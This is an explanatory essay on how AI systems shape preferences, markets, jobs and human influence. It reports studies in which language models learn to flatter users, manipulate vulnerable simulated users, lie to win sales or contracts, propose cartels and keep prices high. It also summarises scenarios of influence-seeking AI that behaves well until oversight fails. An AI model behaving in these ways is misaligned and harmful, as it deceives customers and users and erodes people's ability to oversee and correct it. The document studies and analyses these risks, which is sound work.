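The 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* reports that seeing fewer hostile posts raised people's warmth toward the other party by 2.11 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more lowered it by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers equate each change with three years or more of the rise in partisan animosity in the United States, though both estimates are uncertain. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Effects on anger and sadness appeared while people were reading but not in the final survey.

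Neither change had a significant effect on reposts, likes or time spent, although a larger study might find one. This is encouraging compared with Carroll and colleagues' simulation, where avoiding unwanted shifts reduced engagement by 30%. It may be possible to remove some harmful influence with little loss of engagement.

Together, the experiments suggest that a feed can change people somewhat within weeks and that part of the change can persist. None of them measured how far tastes move over years in response to a given feed, which determines where the loop between feed and tastes settles. The shifts they found give no sign that tastes move as much as the feed does, so runaway change looks unlikely. But a weak response repeated over many rounds could still lead people's tastes to settle somewhere nobody chose.

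### A chatbot update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, during reinforcement learning, the company scores responses by several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The withdrawn update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

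OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and others had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases.

OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good before the release, but none of the required ones measured sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery. The small share of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

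This kind of trial is a weak check on a model that has learned to please users, because both the training and the trial rely on users' approval. A good result could mean that the model is more useful or that it is better at winning approval.

OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model's behaviour was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing.

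In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who would reward them for it. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, so average ratings from a small trial would probably miss the manipulation.

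The GPT-4o episode shows that users' reactions can change a model for the worse, but it isn't evidence that the model changed its users, because the update lasted only a few days and OpenAI published no measurements of such changes. OpenAI did notice that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and it described AI and society as having "co-evolved".

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said that one of its remedies would be to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better aim than engagement, and this change should help against flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret. But a system can also raise long-term satisfaction by changing what satisfies people. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the long-term recommender shifted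 its users most.

### Which preferences should count?

To judge whether an objective is misspecified, we need to know what people want apart from the system, but the system may have helped shape what they want. In the drama example, no setting matches both users' original taste and their present taste. A recommender that shows a drama level of 2 matches their present taste exactly but misses their original taste by 1. One that shows a level of 1 matches their original taste, but their taste then moves to 1.5, so it misses their present taste by 0.5.

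*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adds this problem to the standard model of an AI that acts step by step. Normally, an action changes the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. In the paper's model, the reward function has a parameter for the person's current preferences, beliefs or emotions, which actions can also change. The paper shows that existing alignment techniques may then systematically encourage questionable kinds of influence.

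Scoring a system against people's initial preferences would avoid rewarding it for changing them, but would also count learning to like jazz as a failure. Random recommendations aren't a neutral baseline either, because they draw on what people have posted, which earlier rankings may have influenced.

Asking people directly doesn't settle what they would want on reflection. Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets in their audit by what users said they wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. These users may have wanted that on reflection, or years of ranked feeds may have taught some of them to want it.

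Comparing a system's output with people's preferences works when every plausible standard leads to the same judgement. The political tweets in the audit, for example, did poorly even by the current preferences of long-time users. The comparison fails when people like the output because the system has changed their preferences. Someone then has to decide which preferences count, and a company that scores its system on current reactions has in effect chosen the latest ones.

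## AI agents trained to win customers, votes and attention

A recommender system can raise its score by changing what its users want. An AI that writes advertisements can also raise its score by making false claims. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether language models learn to do this when training rewards them for winning over an audience.

### Three simulated markets

Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

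The audience was a third language model, GPT-4o-mini, which played 20 people with different life stories. For each item, the model in training wrote two messages, and each simulated person read both, wrote some thoughts and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In the first, a model learned to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the second, which they call text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's thoughts, which can show what made a message work.

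El and Zou measured harm by having GPT-4o compare each message with the product description, biography or article it was based on. One trained model, for example, advertised a watch case as silicone, although the description didn't mention silicone. El and Zou checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and mostly agreed with them, but GPT-4o had missed four of the ten cases in which they thought a post encouraged harmful behaviour.

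The table shows the results of text feedback. "Wins" is the share of contests the trained model won against its untrained version, so 50% is a tie.

| Market and harm | Qwen: wins | Qwen: harmful messages | Llama: wins | Llama: harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
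| Elections: populism | 53.0% | 26.69% → 29.87% | 54.9% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging harm | 57.5% | 1.60% → 1.86% | 52.4% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten cases, and the other training method produced the same pattern. The clearest effect was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024.

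The sales result is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The election figures likewise combine one model's gain with the other's harms. Most of the 14% rise also comes from a single low reading for the untrained model. GPT-4o graded each set of pitches three times, flagging 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained Llama's pitches and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the trained model's.

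El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of life stories. The trained models again won more often, and populism and misrepresentation again rose. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The harms that appear seem to depend on what the audience likes. One could also dispute that populism is a harm, since some candidates are sincere populists.

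El and Zou attribute the harm to market competition, but both messages in each training contest came from the same model. A company without rivals could train on its customers' choices in the same way and get the same result. The harm in the experiment therefore comes mostly from training the model to win approval from an audience that sees only the message. Rivalry would presumably matter more outside the experiment, where a firm that refused to train its model this way might lose customers to one that did.

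### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also adapt without training, by revising its own instructions after it loses a sale. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied what agents learn this way. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a contract. Each agent had a private profile of its true abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played both the client, who knew only what the bidders said, and an auditor, who could see the profiles and counted false claims. The bidders were six leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

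When the instructions said nothing about deception, the bidders made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round contests. Permission to deceive increased the share of deceptive statements for all six models (from 64% to 78% for GPT-5), but it changed the number of contracts each model won by at most two out of 50.

In longer contests, where bidders could challenge each other's claims, the reported win rate was lower with permission in six of seven pairings and the same in the seventh. Ying and colleagues conclude that restraint works better than indiscriminate lying. However, each contest has one winner, so if both bidders had permission, a lower win rate for one meant a higher win rate for the other.

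The agents won more often once they could learn. After each session, each agent read the transcript, including its rival's moves, and rewrote its own instructions. When deception was not mentioned, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its statements that were deceptive rose from 64% to 78%. The other five models also won more and deceived more.

Agents that were told to favour honesty when they revised their instructions also reached high win rates, and Gemini won every contest, so the lies did not necessarily win the contracts. But under this guidance Gemini and Kimi K2 still made more than five false claims per contest, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised freely, although the false claims were concentrated in fewer statements. Deceptive strategies carried over better to new situations. When Ying and colleagues tried strategies from one scenario in nine others,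 Qwen won every contest with a deceptive strategy and 67% with an honesty-guided one.

The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which means that once nearly everyone uses it, the few who do something else do worse. To show that, the researchers would have had to put some honest bidders into a population of deceivers and see how they fared. But in this study, each agent revised its instructions only once.

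### A year of running vending machines

Lying can also appear when persuasion is only a small part of an agent's job. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 leading models in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation where typically four agents run competing vending-machine businesses in the same place for a year. Each agent starts with $500, buys stock, sets prices and can email the others. It is told to run its business profitably, and its instructions neither forbid nor encourage deception.

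The agents sent each other 2,583 emails in 20 simulations. Li and colleagues classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. In one such email, Claude Opus 4.6 invited a rival run by Gemini 3 Pro to join other sellers in charging $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water.

About 65% of the misaligned emails made false factual claims, which a program had checked against the simulation's records. Many of these may have been mistakes. The main AI judge read summaries of the reasoning behind 131 of them and found no stated intention to mislead, though the summaries may have left it out. The agents could have avoided many of the errors by checking the bank ledger, which would have settled all 137 false claims about payments.

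Twelve of the models had also run the business without competitors. They made an average profit of $3,076 alone and $1,447 in competition. This comparison covered business outcomes such as profit and survival, not what the models wrote, so it can't show whether competition made them less honest.

Capability didn't predict misconduct across the twelve models. The correlation between a model's profit rank when alone and its share of misaligned emails was −0.07, and there was no sign that stronger models targeted weaker ones. A sample of twelve could easily miss a moderate relationship, but the result doesn't support the hope that models will behave better as they become more capable.

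An agent's circumstances were a better predictor of misaligned emails. The odds that an email was misaligned were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had recently sent the agent a misaligned one, and 1.58 times as high if the agent was short of stock. The link with stock was weaker when other AI models classified the emails. Both results are correlations, but the link with received emails also held when Li and colleagues compared each agent with itself at other times. This suggests that misconduct can spread through an email exchange even if no agent started with a bad goal.

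### Sellers that avoid undercutting each other

Unlike the vending agents, which could propose a cartel in writing, the agents in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) could communicate only through prices. Two agents based on GPT-4 each set one firm's price for 300 periods. Each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and kept notes for later. Each was instructed to maximise its firm's long-run profit, with no suggestion that it should cooperate with the other firm or punish it.

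Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions. One warned against actions that undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, and with the first, profits came close to what a monopolist controlling both firms would earn. A 2026 revision of the paper reports that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

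Each firm's profit per period shows why such prices can last. These profits follow from the experiment's demand formula, when each unit costs 1 to produce.

| Own price | Rival's price | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.93 (monopoly) | 1.93 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 (best undercut) | 1.93 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

If the firms competed only once, a price of 1.93 would not be an equilibrium, because either firm could earn 41.2 by undercutting the other. The only equilibrium would be 1.47, where neither firm can gain by changing its price alone.

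When they meet repeatedly, what each firm chooses is a strategy for the whole series. Suppose both follow the rule "charge 1.93 as long as the other does, and if it ever cuts its price, charge 1.47 from then on". A firm that undercuts gains about 7.4 once and then loses about 11.4 in every later period. This isn't worthwhile if the firm values the next period's profit at more than about 39% of this period's. Neither firm then gains by leaving alone, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium in the strict sense. The threat is also credible, because 1.47 is the best price to charge once the other firm charges it. (It fails if both firms know which period is the last, because nothing deters a cut in that period, and therefore nothing deters one in the period before, and so on.)

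Some evidence suggests that the agents reason this way. Of the 239 sentences in their plans that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues reset simulations to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a price that was higher by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Agents also tended to lower their prices slightly after their rival did.

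Fish and colleagues say only that this behaviour is consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments, and their estimates suggest the punishment was rather mild. With the first version of the instructions, when a rival cut its price for good, a firm eventually cut its own by only about a fifth as much. If that also held for the cut in the table, the undercutter would go on earning about 39 per period, more than the 33.7 it earned before, so undercutting would be profitable and the high prices would not strictly be an equilibrium. A large cut might provoke a stronger reaction than the ordinary price changes behind the estimate. But the high prices could also last because an agent that expects a price war never makes the cut that would test that expectation.

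The effect also varies between models. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first version of the instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the second version, the average price was below the competitive level. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language-model agents divided the market between themselves in a different kind of market, where firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge.

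### How much carries over to real markets

People seem to like the pitches that simulated customers like. El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama and one by the untrained Llama. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost the same rate as in the simulation. But they weren't spending money and had no chance to find out that a claim was false, for example that a watch case wasn't silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims, which might reduce the harm. They didn't test people's reactions to the campaign statements or the social media posts.

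Repeat customers and reputation would probably weaken the deception results most. A seller that expects a buyer to come back, or to warn others, risks future sales when it lies. El and Zou's audience never used what it chose, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their contests may miss the long-term effects of reputation. Li and colleagues come closest to including these effects, because their agents dealt with the same businesses all year. The odds of a misaligned email fell by about 10% every 30 days, and the decline also appeared within individual agents. This is consistent with lying being less profitable among acquaintances, but the agents may simply have settled into routines and had less to negotiate. The recipients were also other businesses, and the study doesn't show how customers would respond to a lie.

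Repetition has the opposite effect on pricing. Firms that compete repeatedly can punish each other for price cuts, so adding repeat dealings to a model of collusion makes high prices easier to sustain.

Garra's experiment included a rule similar to liability law. With the first version of the instructions and no intervention, the average price was 1.73, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. A warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered the average to 1.58. Deducting expected damages from the profits of firms that overcharged lowered it to 1.51, even though nobody had told the agents about the rule. Each figure comes from only seven runs, and applying the rule required knowing the competitive price, which a real court would have to estimate.

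Adding a third seller that chose random prices around 1.47 had an even larger effect, lowering the average price to 1.33, below the new competitive level of 1.38. Variety among sellers might also help. Li and colleagues cite work by Keppo and others in which collusion weakened when the agents differed, as they often would in practice. However, Fish and colleagues still found high prices when firms used different kinds of pricing agents.

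None of the three studies of deception penalized agents for false claims. American consumer law forbids deceptive selling, and El and Zou based their test for misrepresentation on it, so a firm that falsely advertised a case as silicone might be liable. Campaign statements have much stronger legal protection, so limits on them may come from AI companies instead. El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election material through OpenAI's service and were blocked by its safety checks, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

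The small size of some models tested is less of a worry than it might seem, because only El and Zou's main results depend on 8-billion-parameter models. The other studies found deception or high prices in much larger ones. Evidence from actual markets is harder to interpret. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and others in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That could be a sign of collusion, but even a firm with no rivals to collude with might earn more by setting prices better.

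## Firms that automate away their own customers

The sellers in those experiments lied to customers or kept prices high. AI could also do harm even when it works honestly, cheaply and exactly as its owner wants. A firm that replaces workers with machines saves their wages, but the workers lose income they would have spent, partly with that firm and partly with its rivals. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry where this automation leaves both workers and owners worse off.

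### Five firms and a lost wage

Suppose five identical firms share an industry's sales equally. A task costs 10 when a person does it and 7 when a machine does, so automating it saves 3. The displaced worker had spent the whole wage in this industry and finds no other income, so demand falls by 10 and each firm loses 2 in sales. The firm that automates gains 3 − 2 = 1, and each of the other four loses 2.

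This calculation is the same whatever the others do, so all five automate. Each firm saves 3 but loses 2 through its own decision and 8 through its rivals' decisions, so it ends up 7 worse off. A firm that held back alone would lose 8. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the phantom bookings, but here no machine deceives anyone or ignores its owner's wishes.

In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, when automating has no set-up cost, a firm automates if the saving per task (s) is greater than the lost demand (ℓ) divided by the number of firms (N). With a saving of 3 and a loss of 10, firms automate if there are four or more.

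| Number of firms | Own share of the lost demand | Gain from automating | Result for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −7 | doesn't automate, loses nothing |
| 3 | 3.33 | −0.33 | doesn't automate, loses nothing |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 | automates, ends 7 worse off |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | automates, ends 7 worse off |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2.9 | automates, ends 7 worse off |

A monopolist that automated would bear the whole loss of customer demand, so it would keep its workers. The incentive to automate is therefore stronger in more competitive industries, which is the reverse of the usual worry about big technology companies.

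The loss depends on what happens to the workers. In the model, ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage, η is the share of lost income that displaced workers recover and λ is the share of income they spend in the industry. The example sets λ at 1 and η at 0, the worst case. If workers recovered 70% of their lost income, ℓ would be 3 and the firms would break even. Cheaper machines also reduce the owners' loss. If a machine did the task for 1 instead of 7, each firm would end only 1 worse off. Owners therefore lose most when AI is barely cheap enough to be worth adopting.

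Falk and Tsoukalas also study a version where each further task costs more to automate than the last, so firms automate only some tasks. In one of their illustrations, there are seven firms, AI costs 30% of the wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their income, and workers spend half of their income in the industry. The firms automate 65% of tasks, although 35% would maximise their combined profit. As a result, workers as a group end up with about 55% of their original income instead of 76%. By the same formulas, the owners earn slightly more than they would with no automation, but less than they would if all the firms stopped at 35%.

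### Why a tax and not a basic income

As a remedy, Falk and Tsoukalas favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss it causes other firms. In the example the tax is 8, so a firm that automates faces the full cost of 10 and keeps its worker. But the tax would not block all automation. If the lost demand were only 2, the tax would be 1.6, and a firm would still gain 3 − 0.4 − 1.6 = 1 by automating.

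Most other policies don't change a firm's decision to automate. Suppose the government pays everyone a basic income, which raises each firm's sales by 4. Each firm ends up 3 worse off instead of 7, and workers have something to live on, but each firm still gains 1 by automating. A 50% tax on profits cuts that gain to 0.5, so firms still have a reason to automate. Falk and Tsoukalas add that their result on basic income covers only payments that go equally to people with and without jobs.

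Retraining reduces excess automation by raising the share of lost income that displaced workers recover. In the version with rising costs, it eliminates the excess only if they recover all of that income. If their new jobs paid better than their old ones, competing firms would automate too little, because most of the new spending would go to each firm's rivals.

The case against giving workers a share of profits is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. In the five-firm example, if the law gave workers half of all profits and they spent it in the industry, a firm's lost sales would also reduce that spending. The formulas imply that each firm would then bear a third of the demand it destroys instead of a fifth. Its loss would be 3.33, more than the saving of 3, so no firm would automate. Falk and Tsoukalas's proof that profit-sharing cannot close the gap applies to the version with rising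 costs. With 100 firms, however, workers would need about 98% of profits for the same effect, and no firm would volunteer to share, since most of the extra spending would go to its rivals.

The firms might also agree to limit automation. Fish and colleagues' pricing agents kept prices high without an agreement, perhaps because each predicted that undercutting the other would start a price war. Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that a similar threat would deter firms from automating. Rivals can't easily see how much of its work a firm has automated, and automation is expensive to reverse, so punishment would come too late to undo the damage. A tax authority can check by demanding payroll and purchasing records, but if only one country acted, the automation might move abroad.

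### Where the money goes

An old objection to the idea that firms could automate away their own customers is that income one person loses usually goes to someone else. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff illustrates this objection, known as Say's law, with a shoemaker and a pizza maker. Each makes something partly to buy what the other makes, so supply creates its own demand.

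In the five-firm example, the AI supplier gets 7 of the worker's 10 and the firm keeps 3. In the basic model, neither spends this money in the industry. Falk and Tsoukalas also let firm owners spend there, and show that this shrinks the problem but cannot remove it when the lost demand exceeds the saving. Their formula still leaves out any spending from the supplier's 7. If the supplier, its staff and its shareholders spent the 7 in the industry and the firm's owners spent the 3 there, demand would not fall.

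So the trap arises only if the money goes to people who spend less of it or spend it elsewhere. Spending it elsewhere just moves demand between industries, which would hurt some firms and help others. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the problem would be worse in a model with several industries, because layoffs in one reduce sales in all of them. That follows only if the new recipients don't replace the lost spending, for example because they are rich and save most of what they get, and nobody borrows those savings to build data centres or anything else.

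Falling prices are another possible escape. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that workers do much better if AI is far superior to them than if it is only slightly better, provided it doesn't replace all human labour. Suppose a worker's pay falls from 100 to 60. The worker can buy a third less than before if prices fall by 10%, but three times as much if prices fall by 80%.

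Falk and Tsoukalas find that more productive AI pushes firms to automate even further past the level that is best for them as a group. Each firm expects to take customers from its rivals, but none does because they all expand. Falk and Tsoukalas concede that they measure income in money and so understate what consumers gain from lower prices. Better AI can therefore increase excess automation and still leave people with more to consume.

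### Competing with dead programmers

*Robots Are Us*, a 2015 working paper by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, shows how an economy can also shrink even when every firm sells all it makes. In Kotlikoff's account of the model, people work when they are young, live on their savings when they are old and leave nothing to their children. Producing goods takes capital and code. Young people can write code or become priests, who provide a service that machines can't.

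Then a technical advance makes code last longer. Programmers earn more at first, because buyers will pay more for code that stays useful. Priests become programmers, output rises and the young save more. But later programmers have to compete with old code written by people who are now retired or dead. Nobody now pays a young programmer to write a chess program that can beat humans, because a good one has existed since 1997. Wages fall, the young save less, and the economy ends up with less capital.

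A simplified version with invented numbers shows the whole cycle. Everyone writes the same amount of code, and output is the square root of capital times code. The young save half of their wages, and machines last one generation. Code used to last one generation too, but from generation 1 onward half of it survives into the next. In the table, people foresee future prices, and every starting value is set at 100.

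| Generation | Wages | Capital | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advance | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 116 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 84 | 84 | 112 |
| 3 | 63 | 57 | 100 |
| 4 | 52 | 42 | 88 |
| In the long run | 39 | 25 | 71 |

Capital falls because lower wages reduce savings and because the young spend some of their savings on existing code instead of new machines. In the long run, the economy has twice as much code but only a quarter as much capital, so output is √(2 × 0.25), or about 71%, of its original level. Output is at a record high in generation 2, so an observer at that point might think the advance had been a success.

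The decline isn't inevitable. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) presents a companion model in which better robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when people save little and automated goods can easily replace other goods. In some cases small improvements do harm while large ones help, much as firm owners in the five-firm example lose less when machines are very cheap.

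Much depends on whether parents who profit from automation share the gains with their children. Many economic models assume they do, because they treat a family as a single household that lives forever. Kotlikoff thinks this is wrong, and points to the debts and environmental damage that older generations leave behind. His model instead assumes that parents leave no bequests, which is too extreme because some do. But family generosity may not be enough, since the people who gain the most may not be the parents of those who lose their wages. Sachs and colleagues find that policies that redistribute income between generations can benefit every generation.

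Long-run output can fall without a market failure. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) studies junior jobs where people learn skills for better ones. If machines take the junior jobs, people earn more of their income late in life, so fewer pursue careers that require long experience, and experienced workers become scarce. When the cost savings from automation are small, long-run output falls. Even then, no policy could make one generation better off during this change without making another worse off, whereas in the five-firm trap everyone could gain at once.

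### What people could still earn

Restrepo (2025) argues in *We Won't be Missed* that people could still earn wages if machines could do every job, but that computing would limit how much they could earn. He divides work into bottleneck tasks, which are essential for growth, and supplementary tasks, which are not. As computing power grows, the economy automates all bottleneck tasks but may leave some supplementary work to people.

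A common hope is that wages will stay high because some essential tasks still need a person. In Restrepo's model, that can hold only until machines take over those tasks. After that, a person's wage approaches

computing needed to do the same work × what that computing could earn elsewhere.

If a year of bookkeeping takes 1,000 hours of computing worth $5 an hour, an employer will pay a bookkeeper about $5,000. If a better program needs only 100 hours, the wage falls to $500, unless computing has become more valuable.

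Wages needn't fall to zero even though labour's share of income does. Suppose each worker adds as much output as 2 units of computing. With 100 workers and 100 units of computing, labour produces 200 of the 300 units of output, or two-thirds. With 10,000 units of computing, it produces 200 of 10,200, about 2%, yet each worker still earns the same. But the owners of computing receive nearly everything else, which could also have political effects.

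Firms have reason to hire people only because computing has other uses. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, compare this to people trading with ants. A far more capable partner might still gain from trade if doing the work itself would take time from something better. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated" because future growth doesn't depend on it.

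Displaced workers could also work for one another. If a baker and a carpenter both lose their jobs to machines, the baker can still bake for the carpenter in exchange for repairs. But both need somewhere to live, and the baker needs flour and fuel. If the owners of machines want the same land and energy for data centres, they may outbid them both. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz raised the possibility of such competition in their work on AI and inequality. Wages might then buy very little food, even if software were cheap. As in Song's model, cheap production would do little for people with low incomes and no scarce assets.

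That situation may be a long way off for physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. AI that improved the design and manufacture of robots could shorten that time considerably.

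### Young workers and the limits of the evidence

The clearest signs of change so far are among people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of American workers through June 2026 and finds no economy-wide loss of jobs. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Since November 2022, employment in this age group has fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the others.

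The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Base pay has changed little. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain.

It isn't certain that AI caused the gap. In a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of it emerged before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

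Even if AI is the cause, a decline in jobs for beginners would fit several of these models. Asriyan and colleagues' model fits the age pattern most closely, but its harmful effect, a shortage of experienced workers, would take decades to appear. *Robots Are Us* also models changes over generations, and the early years of those changes can look like a boom. Restrepo describes an economy with far more computing power than today's.

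Researchers could test one prediction of the five-firm trap sooner. A technology that cuts costs should ordinarily raise profits, so Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where profits fall while firms lay off large numbers of people. The effect should be strongest where many firms compete, as in customer support. Payroll records can't show it because they don't include profits or sales. The test could also miss a milder version of the trap. In the seven-firm illustration, profits rise as firms automate the first 35% of tasks and then fall, but at 65% they are still slightly higher than before automation.

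## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence without a takeover

A worker who loses a wage to a machine also loses some say over what the economy produces. Some researchers think people could lose their influence over governments and culture in a similar way, a little at a time, without any AI system seizing power. They call this gradual disempowerment. The idea has two forerunners, one mainly about goals and the other mainly about competition.

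### Steering by what is easy to measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano compares persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. To persuade Bob, a campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't help much with the second task, because nobody can quickly check the result. Machine learning tries out a huge number of strategies, so it should help much more with the first kind of task than the second. For the same reason, it should help much more with reducing reported crime than with preventing crime.

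Christiano expects institutions to use AI to pursue what they can measure, which, as Goodhart's law predicts, would make the measures less reliable. Police forces would lower the number of complaints, eventually by hiding failures and intimidating people. Investors would own increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers would fool them into thinking their money was affecting the world. For a while, people would notice such problems and improve the measures. Once the system became too complicated for them, they would hand this job to AI as well, which would again pursue something easy to measure.

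People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, since they really would be getting richer for a while. Countries that slowed down would fall behind. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano said people could not simply reverse the change later because, by then, nearly all the actors in the world would be AI systems opposed to reversing it.

The essay also describes a more abrupt ending. Training might produce systems that seek influence and would behave well as long as doing so gained them influence. They would have less reason to behave well once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Military leaders might one day give an order and find that nothing happens. Both endings assume that researchers have failed to build AI that tries to do what its operators want.

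### Companies that run without people

Competition is more prominent in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by Andrew Critch. In his story, companies adopt software that can do a manager's job, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, because they can close deals faster that way. Together they cover materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, so the group, which Critch calls the production web, no longer needs anything from other companies.

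People get generous retirement packages and very cheap goods. The cheap goods also make it hard to sue the companies, because the main test in American competition law is harm to consumers. By the time people are sure that the companies are working against their long-term interests, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

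Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate and governments that demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and boom, so the stricter ones relax their rules or lose importance. Every version ends the same way, which he compares to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Competitive pressure similarly keeps the production web moving in the same direction, so fixing one AI system or shutting down one company would change little.

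Critch chose which details to vary, so the retellings make the idea clear but are weak evidence that the outcome is robust. He recommends both giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level.

### Does the measure or the competition do the harm?

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, first took Christiano to mean that competition would force institutions to adopt AI that served narrow measures. He doubted the pressure was strong enough, because police departments and legislatures face very little of it. He also argued that the largest technology companies have enough cash to turn down a harmful tool, and that governments can punish companies that use one.

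Christiano replied that he wasn't predicting stronger competition. He argued that organisations with easily measured goals already tend to do better than others and so gain control of more resources, and that AI would increase their lead by making those goals easier to achieve. Ngo objected that this holds only where success depends on people who judge by the measure instead of the reality behind it. A firm that maximises revenue growth, for example, may go bankrupt sooner than one that aims for sustainable growth. Christiano answered that making money and surviving over the long term are also easy to measure.

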